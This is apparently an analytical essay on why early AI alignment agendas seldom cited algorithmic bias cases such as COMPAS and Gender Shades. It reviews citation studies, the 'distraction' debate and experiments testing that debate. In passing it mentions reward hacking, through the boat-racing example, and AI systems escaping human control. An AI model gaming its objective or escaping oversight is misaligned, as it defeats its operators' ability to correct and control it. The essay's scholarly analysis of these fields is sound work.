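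Some of this separation follows from Silva's definitions, which place social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem. Silva acknowledges this and therefore also recorded each abstract's vocabulary independently of its category. The vocabulary also suggests a separation. Several papers found that toxic-language filters, which are a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English, but these papers present the harm as a matter of ethics.

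Silva also recorded what kinds of evidence the papers use, including the two kinds behind the bias cases. ProPublica studied a deployed risk score, and Buolamwini and Gebru audited commercial products. Such evidence is uncommon in both fields, but more so in safety. Only 0.8% of the safety papers draw on deployed systems and 0.4% on audits, compared with 4.8% and 4.9% of the ethics papers. Nearly 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements of a model's performance.

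These counts miss most passing mentions, however, because Silva classified only titles and abstracts. Some of the classifications are also uncertain. A second model agreed with the first on 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, but agreement was only moderate after correction for chance (kappa of 0.46). The labels for race and social harm were more reliable.

### Do papers mention the other field at all?

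Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closest to measuring citation between the two literatures. They collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers, the latter being everything that FAccT and its sister conference AIES had published since 2018. They then used a language model to judge from the full texts, apart from 19 that were not online, whether each paper referred to the other field or its literature at all.

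It also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and on integration, meaning how far it combines the two fields' concerns in one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count a score of 3 or 4 as high. Papers that are high on both are "critical bridging", those high only on engagement are "radical confrontation", and those high only on integration are "compartmentalized coexistence". The remaining 95.4% of papers score low on both and are classed as "disengagement".

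| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Refer to it, but remain disengaged | 21% | 34% |
| Radical confrontation | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Safety papers mention ethics more often (40%) than ethics papers mention safety (25%). The individual documents suggest the same pattern, since alignment authors often list fairness among related concerns, as Amodei and colleagues did, while most of the landmark fairness papers don't mention alignment. The references in both directions are mostly superficial. Among papers that refer to the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers reject its framing, compared with 0.9% of safety papers.

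The study also finds that words about racial disparity, injustice and face recognition appear almost exclusively in the ethics papers, while words about catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks are distinctive of the safety papers. Few safety papers are therefore likely to discuss *Gender Shades* at any length. The fields overlap most directly on value alignment. About a quarter of the bridging papers and more than a third of the confrontational ones deal with ways to teach machines what people want, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. The bridging papers apply these methods to questions such as whose values a system should follow, while the confrontational ones discuss whether a single target could ever represent disputed values.

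Among the three groups of papers that engage more with the other field, between 42% and 50% treat discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35% of the disengaged papers. But only 18–25% of the more engaged papers work on methods for making systems fairer, compared with 30% of the disengaged ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that authors who engage with the other field tend to cite discrimination as a harm without contributing fairness methods. Most of these individual differences are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the pattern is only tentative.

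In a separate comparison of titles and abstracts, the two groups' language has become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of the recent change may come from researchers using AI tools that make their prose more alike.

The reliability of the 75% and 60% figures depends on the language model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked its scores on 272 papers, and their first round of judgements agreed with those scores only moderately (kappa 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Where they disagreed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Because of these changes, the higher kappas are not independent evidence that the model was right, although the paper calls the check independent. The checks covered only these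 two scores, and the paper reports no separate test of the yes-or-no answers behind the 75% and 60%.

The percentages also include papers that refer to a field without citing any work in it. Under the model's instructions, a paper counts as referring to safety even if it only names the field in a sentence. The percentages don't show which works the papers cite, either. A safety paper could count because it cites *Gender Shades* or because it says in passing that ethics is important.

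### What a direct count would need

A search of recent preprints found no study that counts citations between the two literatures, though one may exist elsewhere. Such a count would need a clear definition of which papers belong to each literature, the direction of every citation between them, and a baseline that accounts for the size of each field.

Defining the two literatures is the hardest part of measuring the distance between them. *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative survey by Juric and colleagues, searched three databases for work on eleven areas of AI safety, including fairness, AI ethics and AI privacy as well as value alignment and reward hacking. The survey marks fairness, value alignment and reward hacking with the same letter, S, apparently for "specification", the problem of stating what a system should do. By that definition *Gender Shades* would be a safety paper, and an alignment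 paper that cited it would not be citing a separate literature.

The set of safety papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study builds on their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which looked for papers on AI or machine learning with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search closed on 1 November 2023. It returned 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential works added another 117. After a full reading, 383 papers remained, most of them peer-reviewed.

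The largest group of papers reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* is about noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some of its labels are wrong. The review aimed to show that AI safety is much broader than the study of human extinction, and it supports that claim well. But a paper on noisy labels has no more reason to cite Bostrom than ProPublica. If a corpus includes hundreds of such papers, a low rate of references to ethics may reveal little about alignment researchers in particular. The review gives each paper's Google Scholar citation count as of January 2024, but not which fields the citations came from.

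A narrow definition of safety produces the opposite problem. Silva counts only research on highly capable systems as safety and puts general robustness and most explanation methods in a separate category, which makes safety about half the size of ethics. In Roytburg and Miller's data, where robustness and explainability count as safety, the two fields are almost equal in size. A study of cross-citation would have to fix its definitions before looking at any reference lists, and ideally report results under both a broad and a narrow one.

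The direction of each citation is easier to record, because a reference list shows who cites whom. Roytburg and Miller give direction as one reason citations are difficult to use for measuring separation. But direction is needed to tell whether interest ran both ways, and the links in a co-authorship network have none. The count would also have to compare each paper only with works that already existed.

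Finally, researchers are more likely to cite a large field than a small one even if they pay no special attention to either. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can change the result.

| | Alignment papers | Fairness papers |
|---|---|---|
| Total references | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| References to the other literature | 800 (1%) | 250 (0.5%) |
| Other literature's share of the AI papers they could cite | 2% | 0.5% |
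| Actual rate compared with chance | half | equal |

*All figures are illustrative.*

There are four times as many fairness papers to cite as alignment papers. Adjusting for that, alignment authors cite fairness work half as often as they would by chance, and fairness authors cite alignment work exactly as often as expected. Without the adjustment, the second row makes alignment authors look twice as open to the other field as fairness authors. The same correction could alter Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that safety papers mention ethics more than ethics papers mention safety, because they have no such baseline. Their two collections are nearly the same size, but this reflects how they gathered the papers, not how many each field had produced.

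Even a careful count would not separate passing mentions from evidence, so somebody would have to read a sample of the citing passages. Counting the bias cases would be simpler in one respect, because a researcher could search a fixed set of reference lists for *Machine Bias*, *Gender Shades* and the Reuters report. But that search would miss authors who describe a case without naming it or cite a different article about it, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker did in their timeline.

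## Why did many alignment writers leave the cases out?

Writers' own statements and the dates of their work are better evidence of why they left a case out than citation counts, which can't explain an omission. Five explanations are worth testing: alignment writers may have defined their subject in a way that excluded discrimination, studied a different kind of software, worried more about future catastrophe, worked apart from fairness researchers, or distrusted them.

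### An example that Amodei used only in speech

Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, knew about the Google Photos error and thought it illustrated his subject. On a podcast ten weeks after the paper came out, Seth Baum asked him how he had become interested in safety (transcript in Conn, 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*). Amodei described speech recognisers that did well on American speakers and badly on accented ones. He said his work at Google had strengthened this worry, and gave the photo app's "incredibly offensive" label as an example.

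Later he used the same error to explain distributional shift, one of the paper's five problems. He said Google had trained the app largely on pictures of white people, so it made a bad guess about a face unlike any it had seen, when it should have detected that the picture was unfamiliar and been more cautious. His claim that the app had "never seen an individual with different skin color" was probably too strong, since a former Google employee later wrote that the training data included people of all races.

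The interview weakens the explanation that the cases were out of scope. Amodei and his co-authors had left fairness to other researchers, which is a good reason for the paper to have no section on discrimination. But in the interview Amodei treated a racist error as an ordinary case of distributional shift, and the paper's discussion of that problem doesn't mention the error. He didn't explain the omission. He and his co-authors may have been reluctant to use an embarrassment at Google, where three of them worked, but that is a guess.

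A paper's stated scope can also depend on its intended readers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 agenda, was written for academics, according to a post in the "Pragmatic AI Safety" series, which Hendrycks co-wrote. The post explains that many academics would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Two of the agenda's four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. However, if authors play down extinction to win over sceptical academics, they have more reason to use familiar cases such as COMPAS.

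### Software that acts and software that scores

Amodei told Baum that he had recently become most interested in reinforcement learning because it is often used in robots, self-driving cars and other systems that act on their surroundings. He thought more could go wrong once software controlled physical things directly. His examples didn't include software that only scores people, as COMPAS does.

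Researchers on existential risk often had more capable machines in mind. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) observes that many of their scenarios assume AI at or above human level, and that the researchers "rarely, if ever" ask how contemporary systems could threaten humanity's survival. This is a position paper's impression, not a count, but it fits MIRI's first agenda and the 2018 literature review on AGI.

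The type of system explains why the cases were not central to these documents, but not why they were missing from the examples. Alignment writers did use classifiers as examples when one illustrated a point well. The speaker who presented MIRI's second agenda used a panda that a classifier mistook for a gibbon, and the literature review referred readers to the story about tanks. Both examples involve image classifiers, as did the Google Photos case.

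### Future catastrophe and neglected problems

Amodei told Baum that everyone he had met wanted to prevent unintended behaviour, unfair treatment, economic harm and internet security problems, whereas critics often suppose that alignment writers considered discrimination unimportant. He counted himself among those interested in fairness. He also called research "a process of specialization", though he was defending colleagues who only wanted to build better speech recognisers and leave social effects to others.

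Amodei described his disagreement with people who worried about superintelligence as "tactical". He wanted problems he could test on current systems, hoping the results would help with more powerful ones. COMPAS met that standard, since ProPublica's data were public.

Andrew Critch later rated research areas out of ten for relevance and neglect in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, although he and Krueger had declined to judge the importance of the issues they left out of their report on extinction. He gave fairness in machine learning 6 for relevance, the same as research on how people and robots interact, and gave accountability 8, the same as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). His three scores for the neglect of fairness fell from 7 to 3 to 2. Critch seems to have thought that fairness mattered for human survival but that other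 people were increasingly taking care of it. That is a reason for an alignment researcher to work on something else, but only a weak reason to avoid fairness cases as examples.

Blunter claims about priority appear on internet forums. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists common replies to people who want more attention for present harms. One is that a "fast take-off", in which AI improves too quickly for people to respond, is more urgent than "bias and discrimination". Another is that present problems affect fewer people than extinction would. The post disputes these replies and argues that people have limited attention for AI.

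A commenter on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the same dispute, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" had "derailed" his cause. Another commenter defends this thinking, arguing that a superintelligent system that truly shared human values would not be racist, and that stopping the development of superintelligent systems would also buy time to deal with present harms. The commenter adds that fixing one biased program would do nothing about superintelligence.

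The second commenter is right that the two kinds of work don't help each other equally. But halting superintelligence development would leave COMPAS in use. Both comments are weak evidence about motives. The quotation is second-hand, and the comments were made years after the first agendas, so they can't show what anyone was thinking in 2016.

### Separate careers

Roytburg and Miller attribute the division between safety and ethics research to different methods, employers and intellectual origins. They trace safety research to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They trace ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. On this view, an author trained in one tradition would seldom come across the standard cases of the other.

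Their co-authorship network can't confirm this because it starts in 2020, after most of the agendas that omitted the cases. The separation could equally have caused the earlier omissions or resulted from them.

Roytburg and Miller also describe a "Scoping Argument", in which engineers find ethics researchers' recommendations too vague to build into software. A programmer may not know what to change in response to a call for "justice", for example. Roytburg and Miller don't test whether this vagueness keeps the fields apart, and it can't explain the omission of COMPAS, because Chouldechova expressed that dispute in a single equation at least as precise as most of what the alignment agendas contained.

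The two sides were aware of each other. *Concrete Problems* cited six works on fairness. Ariel Conn, who introduced the podcast, had watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer. She noticed that some researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described problems of control, transparency and bias that she thought would matter for advanced AI too. Baum, whose job was to think about global catastrophe, attended one of the symposia. He called the Google Photos error a "classic example" of a system's failure and asked who should be liable for it.

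### The public quarrel

On 25 June 2016, four days after *Concrete Problems* appeared, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research published an opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, in the *New York Times*. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence from Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and others had attracted millions of dollars, and called the worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples included the Google Photos error. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she said the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to "affluent white men", for whom an artificial "apex predator" was perhaps the biggest threat.

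Crawford was right that biased software was already harming people. Her remark about affluent white men also suggests another reason many alignment writers left the cases out, though it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous. People whom software treats well are less likely to think of discrimination when they need an example of failure. Joy Buolamwini, by contrast, came to her research through software that had failed her. This explanation is plausible but hard to test from published texts. Amodei's interview also shows that a researcher could be troubled by the Google Photos error without being its victim.

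The quarrel became much more public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, researchers who worked on present harms objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored what the industry was already doing. They add that the tension was several years old by then.

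In May 2023, many scientists and executives signed a statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that other AI risks were "as important, and are much more urgent", and that a person misusing AI would probably cause similar harms long before a machine acted alone. In June, Timnit Gebru spoke at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. According to a press report summarised by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), she regarded the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who had themselves invested heavily in AI. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI companies of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

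These critics were mostly criticizing companies and their executives. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a firm can gain from discussing a hypothetical disaster instead of its current products. It applies less well to Bostrom, who was writing about superintelligence before these firms had products to defend, or to *Concrete Problems*, which tried to move the discussion away from superintelligence.

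Bender (2023), in *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, rejected the idea that one field had split into "AI safety" and "AI ethics". The word "schism" implies that the two were once united, and the record mostly supports her objection. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda and Dwork's work on fair classification came from separate groups asking different questions. But in the opening, which OODA Loop reprints, Bender describes one side as people with "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" and the other as people dealing with actual harms, and neither description fits a safety researcher who studied failures in existing software.

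Replies from the safety side were sometimes just as uncharitable. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* claims that concerns about AI ethics are "poisoning the well" for concerns about extinction, because the word "safety" has become unwelcome among American officials. This is the distraction argument in reverse, and the piece offers no data for it. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a safety researcher jokes, more ruefully, that the ethics camp mistakes safety researchers for people who want to speed AI up, while the people who do want to speed it up mistake safety researchers for the ethics camp.

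Some writers on catastrophic risk did find common ground with research on bias. An opinion piece in *TIME* uses work like *Gender Shades* as a precedent, arguing for independent audits of AI companies because audits had already exposed bias in face recognition. It suggests that audits could also catch systems that escape human control.

Mutual distrust is a poor explanation for the early omissions, because most of these exchanges took place after the alignment agendas of 2014 to 2020. Crawford's article came out before the two 2018 documents and could have caused resentment, but neither document gives hostility as a reason for what it leaves out.

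### Does concern about extinction distract from present harms?

Crawford's complaint has become known as the distraction argument. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors explain the distraction by arguing that people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another in deciding what to attend to. The UK House of Lords has also warned policymakers against letting apocalyptic fears distract them, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports.

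Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument in two premises. According to the first, talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets companies steer public debate towards future risks
- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems

The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

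They find the causal claims weakest. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, without any talk of extinction. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite data showing that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, and conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported".

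They concede that some distraction is possible. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, may be a priority for someone worried about present harms and useless to someone worried about extinction. Their evidence on politicians is a handful of American examples. They also argue against a version of the distraction argument that makes strong causal claims, which is easier to refute than the modest claim that attention is limited. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause. His affiliation doesn't refute their analysis, but it is relevant to readers assessing it.

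Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

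People who read about existential risk became more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The test of distraction is what happened to their ratings of present harms, such as bias and misinformation:

| Rating of AI's present harms | Feb 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
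| AI can cause them (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likely within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of impact if they occur (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Effect of reading existential-risk headlines. Blank cells were not part of that experiment's reported results.*

Distraction would make these numbers negative, but only one of them is. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results for the large number of tests they ran, since some will look significant by chance. After the adjustment, only the +0.18 was clearly significant, and its sign is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The −0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051.

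The third experiment did not reproduce the drop, but unlike the second, it had no British participants, and each person rated every statement instead of one of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more cautious than their paper's title. Hoes was also careful when she told the University of Zurich that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

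Participants in the experiments could also rate every danger a 10, while a funder with a fixed budget or an author with a page limit has to choose. Participants read a few headlines once, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the findings count against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. The review also cites researchers who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

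A separate study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. The study measured what might mobilise people, not what they notice, but its results make it less likely that talk of extinction has crowded out everyday concerns.

Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the main textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the most telling testimony. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him as saying that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year before the experiments appeared. He added that the two camps' lobbying had not suffered either. He thought that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, each camp had often benefited from the other, even though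 they generally would not cooperate. This is one person's judgement, but he was giving up a position that favoured his own side.

None of this evidence concerns researchers' choices about what to cite. The distraction argument is more convincing for a single document than for the public, because a document has limited space. Critch and Krueger openly gave up broader coverage to keep their long report focused on extinction. However, a passing mention of COMPAS takes only a line.

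### The same writers, with and without the cases

Writers who used a bias case in one place but not in another provide the best test of why the cases were left out, because their training and beliefs stayed much the same.

| Writer | Without a bias case | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | Podcast, August 2016: Google Photos |
| Stuart Russell | *Research Priorities*, 2015 | *Human Compatible*, 2019: Google Photos |
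| David Krueger | Report on extinction, June 2020 | Paper on agentic systems, 2023: *Gender Shades* |

Russell's example is the weakest because he and his co-authors drafted *Research Priorities* before any of the four cases became public. Krueger's is stronger. He still worried about extinction in 2023, but he was writing with 21 other people for a fairness conference, and any of them could have added the citations. For Amodei, only the setting changed, from a technical paper to a conversation in which someone asked how he had come to care about safety.

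Other exceptions count against the idea that writers' priorities or employers determined whether they cited the cases. Roman Yampolskiy expected general AI to do far more harm, but he still put two bias cases on his timeline. Iason Gabriel worked at DeepMind, as did several people behind the reward modelling agenda. He cited three studies of biased systems in 2021 because he was asking whose values a machine should serve, a question that agenda had set aside.

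Scope is therefore the best-supported explanation, if it includes both the question a text addresses and its intended readers. A focus on agents explains some of the omissions, mainly in work on AGI. Critch's scores are good evidence that neglect influenced his own priorities, but not that it influenced other writers. Separate institutions probably contributed, although nobody has shown that they came first. The claim that distrust kept the cases out has been asserted without evidence, at least for the agendas up to 2020.

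Scope doesn't explain why a writer who needed an example of a bad objective would choose a video game over a risk score, but habit may. At least four works on alignment use the boat-racing program, and the tank story also passed from writer to writer. Writers who take their examples from papers they already cite would keep repeating the boat-racing one, whatever they thought of COMPAS. Tracing which earlier paper each author cites for that example could test this.
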